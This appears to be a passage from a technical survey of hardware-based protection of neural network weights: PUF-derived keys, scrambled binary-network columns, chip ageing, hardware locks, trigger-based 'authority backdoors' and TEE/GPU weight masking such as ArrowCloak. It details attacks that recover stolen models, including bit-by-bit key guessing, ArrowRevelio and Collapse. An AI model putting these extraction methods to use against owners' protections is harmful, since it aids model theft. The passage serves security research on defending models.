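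Suppose the owner wants a chip to reproduce the key 10, and six of its cells start up as 101 001. The owner writes each key bit three times, which gives 111 000, and combines the two strings with XOR:

$$101\,001 \oplus 111\,000 = 010\,001$$

The result is the helper data, which the device can store openly. Next time, one cell comes up wrong and the chip reads 100 001. XORing this reading with the helper data gives 110 000, and a majority vote in each group of three gives the correct key, 10.

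The helper data can leak a little about the key. An attacker who sees the helper data 010 for the first group knows that the cells were 101 if the key bit is 1, and 010 if it is 0. If ones and zeros are equally common, the attacker learns nothing about the key from this. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) measured 59.6% ones on its chips. At that rate, 101 is about one and a half times as likely as 010, so the attacker would guess this bit correctly about 60% of the time.

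Real designs use better error-correcting codes than repeating every bit three times. *SecuCode* (2018) reads 248 cells in eight blocks of 31. Each block tolerates three errors and yields 16 bits of a 128-bit key. At most 0.94% of the selected bits were wrong between 0 and 40°C. If errors occurred independently at that worst rate, about one attempt in 600 to recover the key would fail. *PUF for the Commons* gives the usual target as one failure in a million.

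Tolerating more wrong bits can take a lot of memory. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) used a different kind of extractor, which needed 30 KiB of helper data to tolerate four wrong bits in a 128-bit fingerprint and 1,600 KiB to tolerate eight.

### Why the copied file fails elsewhere

Once a chip has a stable key, the owner can encrypt the weights for that chip alone. In *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023), a server records the chip's response to a chosen input, called a challenge. The server uses this response to encrypt the weights, then sends them out with the challenge. The chip decrypts the weights by reproducing the response. If the cipher is good, a different chip gets only noise because its response is different. The device never stores the key, so a thief can't find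 it by reading the device's permanent memory.

However, a PUF does not protect the weights after decryption. The 2023 design writes the decrypted weights into memory that keeps its contents without power, where a thief with the right equipment could read them.

The customer, such as a phone's owner, may also control the software that reads the PUF. Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system or a driver may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, then record and replay its responses.

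Ordinary hardware doesn't always offer a usable PUF either. Van Aubel and colleagues found one in the Nvidia GTX 295, an old graphics card, but none in a newer card or in the AMD processor they examined most closely. By the time the operating system started, some of that processor's registers held data left by the start-up program, including the text "GNU core". According to Li and Merchant, software can usually read SRAM start-up values only at boot. PUFs based on the timing of main memory can be read at any time and respond in 3 to 90 milliseconds, but the device must let software change the timing settings.

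### Columns swapped by key bits

A binary neural network, whose weights are all +1 or −1, suits small devices because it needs little memory and power. Some experimental chips store such a network in resistive memory (RRAM), where each cell's electrical resistance represents a weight and the memory itself does the multiplication. RRAM keeps its contents when the power is off, so a thief can take the chip apart and read the weights. Decrypting them before every use would use up the energy that the design is meant to save.

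Rajendran (2025), in *Secure Computing Systems using Emerging Technologies*, a doctoral thesis, includes a scheme that leaves the weights scrambled in memory and uses a PUF key to undo the effect. The weights of one neuron occupy one column of the matrix W, and neuron k computes

$$Y_k = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j W_{jk}X_j - B_k\Big)$$

where X is the input, also made of +1s and −1s, and B is a threshold for each neuron. A layer with 512 neurons has 256 pairs of adjacent columns, and each pair gets one key bit. If the bit is 1, the owner swaps the two columns and their thresholds.

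Suppose the first two neurons should output (+1, −1). After a swap they output (−1, +1), and on the right chip the key bit sets a simple switch that swaps them back. On any other chip, the next layer receives the values in the wrong order.

The test network had three such layers and read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Without the key, its accuracy fell from 96.04% to 52.96%. A separate 256-bit key for each layer would give 2⁷⁶⁸ possible keys. But the scrambled network still read about half the digits correctly, which is a bad sign because guessing would get one in ten right.

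### Guessing the key one bit at a time

Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, assume a thief who has read the swapped weights out of the chip, knows the architecture and has 5,000 labelled digits. The thief first guesses that every key bit is 0, then tests the bits in turn. For each bit, the thief measures the network's accuracy with the two corresponding columns as they are and with them exchanged, and keeps the more accurate order.

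This works if a correct guess helps even while many other bits are still wrong. A 128-bit key then offers very little protection:

$$2^{128}\approx 3.4\times 10^{38}\ \text{trials together},\qquad 2\times 128 = 256\ \text{trials one bit at a time}$$

Judging by the times Basak and colleagues report, one trial takes about 0.85 seconds. At that rate, the 256 trials would take less than four minutes, while trying all the keys would take some 10³¹ years. Even if the thief went through the bits three times to correct early mistakes, that would take only 768 trials, and doubling the key length would double that number.

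About half of the 256 pairs start out swapped, and undoing all the swaps raises accuracy from 58% to 96%. Each correction adds an average of 0.3 percentage points, or 15 more of the 5,000 digits classified correctly, which is a small but measurable signal. If two neurons respond to much the same thing, their order hardly affects the score, so the thief may get that pair's bit wrong but will lose little accuracy.

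Basak and colleagues also tried guessing bits in groups, to catch swaps that help only in combination. Their unprotected network was 96.45% accurate.

| Bits guessed together | Trials | Key bits recovered | Accuracy restored | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 85.1% | 93.5% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 1,024 | 85.6% | 93.6% | 14.5 minutes |
| 8 | 8,192 | 87.0% | 93.9% | 59 minutes |

Nearly 40 of the 256 bits were still wrong in the fastest version, and the stolen network read 93% of the digits anyway.

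Basak and colleagues looked for the swaps and never attacked the PUF circuit. Their attack doesn't depend on which key produced the swaps, so using a better PUF or hashing its key first would have made no difference.

The experiment has two weaknesses. It used the same key for all three layers, so each guess corrected three swaps at once. Separate keys would triple the number of bits and probably make each one harder to judge. The comparison with training from scratch also overstates the attack's benefit. A binary network that Basak and colleagues trained from scratch on the same 5,000 digits reached only 59%, but a simple ordinary classifier would normally exceed 90% with that much data. The attack defeats the protection, but an attacker gains little from it on a task this easy.

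### Adding sign changes to the swaps

Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures*, combine the swaps with sign changes like those in HPNN. Reversing a whole column also requires adding 2 to the reversed threshold. The sum and threshold are both even here, and a neuron outputs +1 when they are equal. If both are 4, reversing them makes both −4, so the neuron still outputs +1, which the chip would wrongly turn into −1. Adding 2 raises the threshold to −2, so the neuron outputs −1 and the chip turns it back into +1.

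With all three layers protected, accuracy without the key was about 10%, and the extra circuits added less than 1% to power consumption. Protecting all three should also make the bit-by-bit attack harder to start, because the key now has more than 2,000 bits and correcting one of them may not raise accuracy above chance.

The attack paper covers only column swaps, and nobody appears to have tested these combinations. An attacker might do better by watching the score for the correct digit, which changes before the final answer does, or by adjusting all the unknown signs together, as the learning attack on HPNN did. The same question arises for the keyed reordering scheme in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025), which added less than 10% to area, delay and power in simulation.

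### Chips aged on purpose

Transistors wear out, and high voltage speeds this up. *Older and Wiser* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this wear as the secret. The design is for chips that calculate inside SRAM by adding up small voltages from many cells. An aged cell still stores the right bit but contributes less voltage.

Suppose three cells hold the weights +1, +1 and −1, and every input is 1. The sum is 1. If the second cell has aged so much that it contributes only 0.24, the sum is 0.24, which the chip rounds down to 0. The owner ages a random selection of cells, measures the result and fine-tunes the network to suit it. The training minimises

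$$L = L_{\text{aged}} - \lambda L_{\text{normal}}$$

so it rewards good answers on the aged chip and bad ones on a normal chip. With 90% of the cells aged, networks of five types kept nearly their original accuracy on the authorised chip. On normal chips they did little better than guessing, which means about 10% on CIFAR-10.

These results all come from simulated chips, so it isn't known how precisely a manufacturer could age a real one. In the simulations, five or ten years of ordinary use lowered ResNet's accuracy by at most one percentage point, and random errors of up to 10% in the degree of ageing lowered a small network's accuracy by at most the same amount.

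Lin and colleagues did not test any attacks. They calculate that a chip with about a million cells has 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible ageing patterns. Using this number to measure the difficulty of an attack again assumes that a thief must guess the state of every cell at once. By their figures, a fresh cell adds one step to the chip's reading and an aged cell adds about a quarter of a step, which rounds down to zero. A customer who could load test weights and read the raw sums could therefore find the aged cells one by one. Lin and colleagues assume that the finished chip doesn't allow this, although the owner needs a way to measure the pattern before fine-tuning.

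A thief who knew the pattern of aged cells could run the network without the chip by imitating those cells on an ordinary server, as the owner does when fine-tuning it. The scheme also assumes that the thief has no training data, so it is unclear how much data a thief would need to fine-tune the stolen weights for a normal chip.

### Worse on the wrong hardware, or useless

Clifford and colleagues distinguish soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware, from hard locks, which should make it no better than guessing.

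Their soft locks exploit the fact that chips differ in the shortcuts they support. Some can skip weights that pruning has set to zero, and some calculate with 8-bit numbers while others don't. The owner fine-tunes the model so that it works in the form the authorised chip uses and fails in the form a thief would probably want:

$$L = L_{\text{authorised}} + \lambda\,(5 - L_{\text{other}})^2$$

The second term pushes the error in the unwanted form up to 5, a very high value. One ResNet-18 scored 93% on CIFAR-10 in the authorised form and about 10% with a quarter of its weights pruned. A 16-bit model locked against 8-bit integers scored 90% in its authorised format and 28% when converted to 8-bit integers. The lock couldn't separate two 8-bit formats, because accuracy in the authorised one also fell, to 47%.

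A thief can imitate the authorised chip in software. This roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, but many thieves would accept that slowdown.

A soft lock gives weak protection. Retraining removed most of the damage in about five passes through the data when the lock targeted 50% pruning, but it worked less well for lighter pruning. Sometimes just adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy.

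For a hard lock, the owner takes a fingerprint of the hardware, turns it into a key and uses the key to encrypt or shuffle the weights. The fingerprint determines the entire shuffle, so a key with one wrong bit gives an unrelated order, and the attack on the column swaps wouldn't work. A ResNet-18 scored 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with any other, so the lock's security depends on how hard the fingerprint is to guess or copy.

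One fingerprint counts the clock cycles a GPU needs to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. In Clifford and colleagues' tests on the small ResNet, each guess took 0.3 seconds of processor time with AES and 2.7 seconds with shuffling. Trying every value on one processor core would take 3.6 days with AES and 33 days with shuffling. A hundred cores would need less than eight hours for either.

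An AES key is quicker to search for because decrypting with a wrong key gives evenly distributed bytes, while real weights cluster around zero. A thief can therefore recognise a wrong key without running the network. Clifford and colleagues also tried spreading the weights out evenly before encryption, so that wrong keys would give plausible weights too. This raised the time per guess to 1.3 seconds. The slower search helps a little if the key is weak and is unnecessary if it is strong.

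A thief who can get a GPU of the right type doesn't even need to guess, because cards of the same type generally give the same count. Clifford and colleagues also printed the values for eight GPUs in their paper. A second fingerprint, which uses rounding errors in a series of calculations, is also the same on every GPU of a given GPU model running the same software.

Only the third option, a PUF, can single out one chip and provide more than 256 bits. For GPUs, Clifford and colleagues rely on Van Aubel and colleagues' result from the old GTX 295.

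All the hard locks restore the plain weights in memory when the model loads, so they don't stop someone who controls an authorised machine. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks is secure on its own.

### A trigger in every picture

A backdoored network misbehaves when its input contains a hidden pattern, or trigger. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses this, so the network behaves properly only when the trigger is present. In the paper's main example, the authorised device adds a patch of three by three pixels to every picture, with a pattern derived from a hardware fingerprint. The owner trains the network on patched pictures with the right labels and on similar unpatched pictures with random wrong labels.

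A protected ResNet-18 scored 94.13% on CIFAR-10 with the trigger and 6.02% without it. The second score is below the 10% expected from guessing because the network was trained to give wrong answers without the trigger. On CIFAR-100, it scored 69.90% with the trigger and 13.74% without it, compared with 76.35% for an unprotected network and 1% for guessing.

Fine-tuning on 100 pictures didn't restore the network, but that is a very small test. The successful attacks on passport layers used 1,000 to 5,000 pictures.

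Yang and colleagues then broke their own lock. They kept the weights fixed and searched for any pattern Δ and mask m that made the network give the right answers:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

The mask determines how much of the picture x the pattern covers. The substitute trigger, trained on labelled pictures with ordinary methods, restored ResNet-18's accuracy to 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 68.41% on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it restored ResNet-18 to only 14.10%, compared with 53.03% for an authorised user.

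As a defence, Yang and colleagues trained the network on noisy pictures, then had it classify many noisy copies of each picture and took the most common answer. This cut accuracy with the substitute trigger to 14.18% on CIFAR-10. But authorised accuracy fell to 78.48% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.55% to 62.75% on traffic signs, losses that few customers would accept.

This method, randomised smoothing, guarantees mathematically that small changes to a picture can't alter the answer. This gives only limited protection against a thief. The real trigger has to turn wrong answers into right ones, so it must be too large a change for the guarantee to cover, and a thief can try triggers just as large.

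An easier attack is to copy the patch. Because it is the same on every picture, a customer who can see what the device feeds to the network can reuse the patch anywhere.

### New models and broken chips

A hardware lock also has to keep working through years of updates and repairs. The papers mostly don't measure this, so the entries below are inferred from how the schemes work.

| Lock | Preparing a device | Releasing a new model | Replacing a broken chip |
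|---|---|---|---|
| Column swaps with a PUF | Enrol the chip | Swap columns for each chip | Enrol the new chip and swap again |
| Deliberate ageing | Age and measure the chip | Fine-tune for each ageing pattern | Age a new chip and fine-tune again |
| Soft lock | Nothing | Fine-tune once per chip type | Use another of the same type |
| Hard lock on a chip type | Read one fingerprint per type | Encrypt once per type | Use another of the same type |
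| Hard lock with a PUF | Enrol the chip | Encrypt for each chip | Enrol the new chip and encrypt again |
| Authority Backdoor | Derive a trigger | Train for each trigger | Train for a new trigger |

Ageing is the slowest method to set up. In Lin and colleagues' ageing model, it takes 15 days at 2 volts to raise a transistor's threshold voltage by about half a volt. Training a separate network for every trigger would take even longer, though, if the network were large. An owner could give many devices the same trigger or ageing pattern, but then one leak would unlock them all.

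A software update can lock a paying customer out of a model, because the rounding-error fingerprint changes with the version of the machine-learning software. Clifford and colleagues expect driver updates, minor chip revisions and worn hardware to cause problems too. They suggest letting locks tolerate small differences in the fingerprint, though this would also give an attacker more fingerprints that work.

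Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *RBNN*, found a way to send every customer the same file. Their binary network holds up to seven tasks in one set of weights, and a key rearranges the weights for the task a customer has paid for. The owner sends each device a licence, made by combining the task's key with that device's PUF key. If the task key is 1011 and the PUF key is 0110, the licence is

$$1011 \oplus 0110 = 1101$$

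The device combines the licence with its PUF key and gets 1011 back. A device whose PUF key is 1110 would get 0011 from the same licence, which doesn't work. When a chip breaks, the owner only has to enrol the new one and send a new licence. Deriving a 128-bit PUF key takes about 44,000 clock cycles on a small microcontroller, so it causes almost no delay.

But every device ends up with the same task key in its memory. A customer who manages to read it can publish it, and anyone with the file can then use the model without a licence or a PUF.

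## ArrowCloak: computing with scrambled weights on an untrusted GPU

The hard locks in the previous section leave the plain weights in ordinary memory once the model loads. Many devices have a TEE that could guard the weights while the model runs, but it has no GPU and often very little memory. Arm TrustZone typically offers 16 to 64 MB, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). Speed is just as much of a problem. Xiong et al. (2025) report in *LoRO* that language models ran 112 times slower when the TEE did all the computation.

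The usual compromise is to split the work between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a fast GPU. The GPU multiplies by scrambled weights, and the TEE corrects the result using a small secret stored inside it. The device's owner controls the GPU and can record everything it handles. ArrowCloak, published in 2025, hid the weights better than earlier schemes of this kind and added little work for the TEE. About a year later, two teams recovered working models from it.

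### The price of a random mask

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ArrowCloak, reports that multiplying by the weights makes up about 66% of the calculation in a transformer, and the products inside attention another 25%. The GPU does both, and the TEE does the rest, such as softmax and normalisation.

Papers in this field write the input as a row x and the layer as xW, so each column of W holds the weights for one output. The safest way to hide W is the toy cipher from the first section, with the TEE holding a matrix R of random numbers as the key:

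$$x(W+R) - xR = xW$$

But R has as many entries as W, so computing xR takes the TEE as long as computing xW, and using the GPU saves no time. The TEE also can't compute xR in advance, because x changes with every token.

A practical scheme needs a change that the TEE can undo with much less arithmetic. One option is a low-rank mask, which is a table built from a few columns and rows. For example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 5) give

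$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&5\\6&10\end{pmatrix}$$

For x = (4, 1), the TEE multiplies x by the column to get 4·1 + 1·2 = 6, then multiplies the row by 6 to get (18, 30). This equals xR, but the TEE computes it without using the whole table. A table made from one column and one row has rank one, and adding r such tables gives a mask of rank r.

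The table below counts the TEE's work for one input to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Change to the weights | How the TEE corrects the output | Multiplications or divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense random mask | Subtracts xR | 16.8 million |
| Sparse mask on 1% of the weights | Subtracts the effect of those weights | 168,000 |
| Low-rank mask of rank r | Subtracts the effect of r columns and rows | 8,192 × r |
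| Scaled columns | Divides each output by its factor | 4,096 |
| Reordered columns | Puts the outputs back in order | None |

Most published schemes use one of the changes that take little computation. TransLinkGuard (2024) reorders the columns, with a different order for each layer. SOTER (2022) multiplies a layer by a secret number that it changes from time to time. TSQP (2025) keeps the scale factors of a quantised model in the TEE. NNSplitter alters weights with a very sparse mask. LoRO uses low-rank masks, and Xiong and colleagues report that it takes only 1.49 times as long as their baseline.

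### A scaled arrow keeps its direction

Wang and colleagues noticed that scaling and reordering the columns leaves each column's direction unchanged. If we draw a column as an arrow, scaling changes only its length, and reordering changes only its place in the list.

Suppose a private column is (3, 4) and the scheme doubles it to (6, 8). The model's owner fine-tuned it from a public checkpoint, in which the same column is (3.1, 3.9). The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity:

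$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. It is 0.9996 between (6, 8) and (3.1, 3.9). Another private column, (−4, 3), has a similarity of only −0.03 with (3.1, 3.9). Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, and unrelated arrows in that many dimensions nearly always meet at close to a right angle, so a correct match is easy to recognise.

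Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, recovers the hidden column order by pairing each scrambled column with the public column closest to it in direction. The attacker then rescales each column to the length of its public partner and fine-tunes the model on a small amount of data (less than 1% of the original training set), which the attacker labels by querying the protected model.

ArrowMatch correctly matched more than 98% of the columns in versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer protected by five earlier schemes. The protection made almost no difference to the accuracy of the stolen models, which were on average 1.67 times as accurate as models trained without the scrambled weights, compared with 1.70 times when the thief had the plain weights.

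Some earlier schemes used stronger scrambling. GroupCover (2024) mixes columns within groups, which changes their directions, but the TEE must then do a sizeable share of the full multiplication. Zhou and colleagues add that GroupCover groups columns by similarity, so the public checkpoint may help an attacker guess the groups. ShadowNet (2023) adds a dense mask but lets the GPU compute part of the correction, which reveals information about the mask.

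### One mask direction for every column

ArrowCloak changes the directions by adding multiples of a single secret arrow, v, to all the columns of a layer. The TEE makes v by adding up the private columns w₁, w₂ and so on, each multiplied by a random whole number k. It then picks a scale p and a mask coefficient q for each column, and computes

$$v = \sum_j k_j w_j,\qquad \bar w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

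Finally, it reorders the columns. If D is a diagonal matrix of the scales and P is the reordering, the GPU receives

$$W_{\text{exposed}} = W\,(D + kq^{\top})\,P$$

Take a layer with the three columns below, and let every k be 1, so that v is simply their sum, (0, 0, 5).

| Private column | p | q | Exposed column, before reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1) | 2 | 4 | (6, 8, 22) |
| (−4, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 | (−4, 3, 17) |
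| (1, −7, 2) | 1 | 5 | (1, −7, 27) |

All three exposed columns now point closer to the third axis than to their original directions, which is what defeats ArrowMatch.

The TEE can still correct the outputs with little computation. For the input x = (1, 2, 1), the GPU multiplies by the first exposed column and returns 6 + 16 + 22 = 44. The TEE computes x·v = 5, subtracts 4 · 5 to get 24, and divides by 2. The result is 12, the same as multiplying x by (3, 4, 1). The TEE computes x·v only once per layer for each input and reuses it for every column.

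In BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, this correction takes about 0.2% as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE. The saving in time is much smaller. On a machine with Intel SGX, Wang and colleagues found ArrowCloak 2.83 times faster than keeping the whole model in the TEE. Zhou and colleagues later timed one BERT-base block in their own prototype. ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, including about six for multiplication on the GPU. Most of the remaining time was spent moving data between the GPU and the TEE and correcting the results.

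ArrowMatch did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than against a model kept entirely inside the TEE. But Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to stop ArrowMatch, so this result doesn't show how well ArrowCloak would resist an attack aimed at the mask.

### The claimed link to LWE

To argue that no attack would work, Wang and colleagues turned to learning with errors (LWE), the noisy-equation problem behind homomorphic encryption. Write H for ArrowCloak's whole scrambling, including the reordering. Then

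$$W_{\text{public}} = W_{\text{exposed}}\,H^{-1} + (W_{\text{public}} - W_{\text{private}})$$

This resembles an LWE equation. The attacker knows the public and exposed weights, H⁻¹ is the secret, and the small changes made by fine-tuning correspond to the random errors.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three faults in this argument. The most serious is that the reduction goes in the wrong direction. To rely on the presumed hardness of LWE, a designer has to show that anyone who can break the scheme could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues showed only that the attacker's task can be written in a form similar to LWE, which is also true of many easy problems.

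The arithmetic is also wrong. LWE works with whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiply every matrix by a scaling factor and round. With a factor of 10, 6 = 2 · 3 becomes 60 = 20 · 30, which is false because 20 · 30 is 600. Taking remainders doesn't fix the mismatch, and the published argument has no step that rescales the product.

Finally, LWE requires uniformly random coefficients and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues had checked whether the errors follow a bell curve, and Liu and colleagues repeated the check on other models. All 73 protected layers passed in a BERT model, but only one of 48 passed in a vision transformer, and none of 128 passed in either of two image generators.

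A team led by Chiang had already questioned the LWE argument in July 2026, in a paper on its own system, MOSAIC. The team pointed out that an observer could tell ArrowCloak's outputs from those produced by replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise. The paper gave no practical attack, though, and a scheme with a faulty proof may still be hard to break.

### Finding the mask and taking it away

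Liu and colleagues published an attack called ArrowRevelio in August 2026. It needs only the exposed weights and the public checkpoint from which the owner fine-tuned the model. It makes no queries and uses no training data.

ArrowCloak is vulnerable because every column of a layer includes a multiple of the same arrow, v. This arrow is a sum of hundreds of columns, so it is usually much longer than any one of them and dominates the exposed matrix. The attacker subtracts the average column and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of arrows varies most. The direction of greatest variation is almost exactly that of v.

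Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. If λ is the strength of the mask, δ is the strength of everything else in the matrix, and θ is the angle between the true and estimated directions, then

$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{2\delta}{\lambda}$$

In the worst layer of the three models measured, δ/λ was 0.00059, which guarantees an error below two degrees. The largest actual error was 0.032 degrees. Under the paper's assumptions, δ/λ shrinks as layers get wider, so the mask should be easier to find in a larger model.

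The attacker then removes that direction from both the exposed and the public columns. In the example, this means deleting the third number, so the exposed column (6, 8, 22) becomes (6, 8) and its public counterpart (3.1, 3.9, 1) becomes (3.1, 3.9). The two columns again match almost perfectly. An algorithm then finds the best one-to-one pairing for all the columns together.

What remains is to estimate p and the amount of mask in each column. Comparing (6, 8) with (3.1, 3.9) gives a scale of about 2.006. In the third position, the attacker can't separate the mask from the private weight, so the best available guess is the public value, 1. Dividing by the scale gives

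$$(6,\ 8,\ 2.006)\,/\,2.006 = (2.99,\ 3.99,\ 1.00)$$

The first two numbers are closer to the private column (3, 4, 1) than to the public one, so the attack recovers most of what the owner added by fine-tuning. It loses only the part that lies along the mask.

Liu and colleagues tried it on six fine-tuned models, which they scrambled with ArrowCloak's released code. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In Kvasir-SEG, the model outlines polyps in medical images, and the scores measure overlap with the correct outline.

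| Model and task | Columns matched | Original score | Recovered score | Agreement with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| Vision transformer, Kvasir-SEG | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The other two were fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack matched all their columns, and the recovered models produced much the same images, with differences in detail. Attacking the BERT model took 11.5 seconds.

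The attack depends on having the right checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues used a GPT-2 trained independently by someone else, only 0.09% of the columns matched, and the recovered model was right 51.83% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A thief could tell at once that the checkpoint was wrong, because no exposed column had a clear match. An owner who trains a model from scratch and never publishes an earlier version is safe from ArrowRevelio.

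### More mask directions

ArrowCloak could use several mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, masking the columns of its weight matrices in a 768-dimensional space. The last column of the table compares the TEE's correction with doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE, by number of operations rather than measured time.

| Mask directions | Columns matched | Agreement with original | Arithmetic left for the TEE |
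|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the number of mask directions in advance. The singular values drop sharply after the last mask direction, and counting the values before the drop gave the right number in every layer. Matching still works with 512 mask directions because the other 256 dimensions are enough to recognise a column.

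The recovered model gets worse because the attacker has to use public values in all the masked dimensions. With 512 directions, it agrees with the original about half the time, which is no better than chance on a task with two possible answers. But with that many directions, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

A wider layer wouldn't improve this tradeoff. In a square layer with n inputs and n outputs, r mask directions require about 2nr multiplications in the TEE, compared with n² for the whole layer. The TEE's share of the layer's work is therefore always about twice the share of dimensions masked. If half the dimensions are masked, the TEE does about as many multiplications as it would to compute the whole layer without the GPU.

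### Seven schemes in one formula

Zhou and colleagues took a more general approach in September 2026. They showed that the scrambling in seven published schemes, including TransLinkGuard, SOTER, TSQP, LoRO, NNSplitter and ArrowCloak, is a special case of

$$W_{\text{exposed}} = (W + S + L)\,D\,P$$

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a set of column scales and P a reordering. A designer who stacks more of these steps on top of one another stays within the formula. Two reorderings in a row amount to a single reordering, for example, and the sum of two low-rank masks is another low-rank mask. An attack on the full formula therefore threatens every combination that is cheap enough to use.

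Several schemes change their secret keys every few rounds to improve security, so the GPU receives the same weights scrambled in different ways. The Collapse attack exploits this by comparing at least four of these versions.

The attack first finds which columns correspond by counting dimensions. Suppose each version has a rank-two mask, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 exposed columns fit into 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 dimensions. Each mismatched column adds one more dimension. The attacker swaps columns in and out until the count falls to 36, then matches the columns within the sets and extends the matching to the rest of the layer.

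The two masks together occupy only four dimensions. Separate blocks of columns share these dimensions, so the attacker can identify and remove them. This also removes part of the private weights, but the attacker can recover that part from a second pair of versions with different masks.

This leaves W + S with scaled columns. The attacker matches these columns to those of the public checkpoint by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and looks for individual weights that are unusually far from their public values. The sparse mask probably changed those weights, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Fine-tuning on at most 1% of the training data repairs most of the remaining errors. In a test on BERT-base, Collapse aligned all the columns correctly and found more than 99% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed.

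Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse on five of the seven schemes and on the full formula. They used BERT-base, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task, each run once.

| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|
| None | 91.11% |
| NNSplitter | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 90.63% |
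| TSQP | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| Full formula | 89.97% |
| Whole model in the TEE | 62.51% |

For the last row, the thief had only the public checkpoint and the same 1% of the data. The accuracy in that row looks low. BERT-base reached only 58% on SST-2, although 1% of that dataset is about 670 sentences, which is usually enough to fine-tune it to more than 80%. The stolen weights would therefore probably help a competent thief less than the table suggests. Even so, all six protected models came within about one percentage point of the unprotected one, so the scrambling achieved very little.

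Changing the keys more often gives Collapse more versions to compare. Keeping them fixed wouldn't save ArrowCloak either, since ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

### Mixing columns and rows

All the schemes in the formula keep each private column separate, so Zhou and colleagues designed a defence that mixes them. In the simplest version, the TEE pairs up columns and replaces each pair with two combinations. With the columns w₁ = (3, 4) and w₂ = (−4, 3), it might give the GPU

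$$w_1 + w_2 = (-1,\ 7),\qquad 2w_1 + 3w_2 = (-6,\ 17)$$

Neither matches a single public column. To get the output for w₁, the TEE takes three times the first result minus the second. It mixes the rows of W in the same way and makes a matching change to the input, so the exposed weights become

$$M_X^{-1}\,(W + S + L)\,M_W$$

where each M is a mixing matrix with very few non-zero entries.

Against this version, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as without any scrambled weights. The defence took 903 milliseconds for one BERT-base block, slightly less than ArrowCloak in the same prototype.

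An important limitation, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that they ran Collapse unchanged and didn't try an attack adapted to the new defence. ArrowCloak had looked just as strong against ArrowMatch. Mixing the columns alone would probably not be enough, because a layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs of public columns, few enough to test them all.

The row mixing makes that search harder, but an attacker might be able to work out the mixing from the inputs. Someone who types a prompt can use the public checkpoint to estimate the numbers that enter the first layer, compare them with the mixed numbers that reach the GPU, and solve for the mixing. This would fail if the TEE also hid the inputs with random noise, but doing so has its own drawback.

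### Ten noise vectors instead of fresh noise

To hide an input a, the TEE can add a random vector m before sending it to the GPU, then subtract mW from the result:

$$(a+m)W - mW = aW$$

Computing mW for a new m takes as long as computing aW, so this has the same problem as the dense mask. Saini and colleagues measured the delay on Llama-3-8B with TransLinkGuard-style protection, using a server with Intel SGX. With fresh noise each time, the first token of the answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds.

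Unlike xR, mW doesn't depend on the user's input. As a shortcut, the TEE can therefore prepare a few noise vectors and their products with W in advance, then combine them in random proportions whenever it needs noise. With ten stored vectors, the wait fell to 3.61 seconds, and the memory needed per layer fell from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB.

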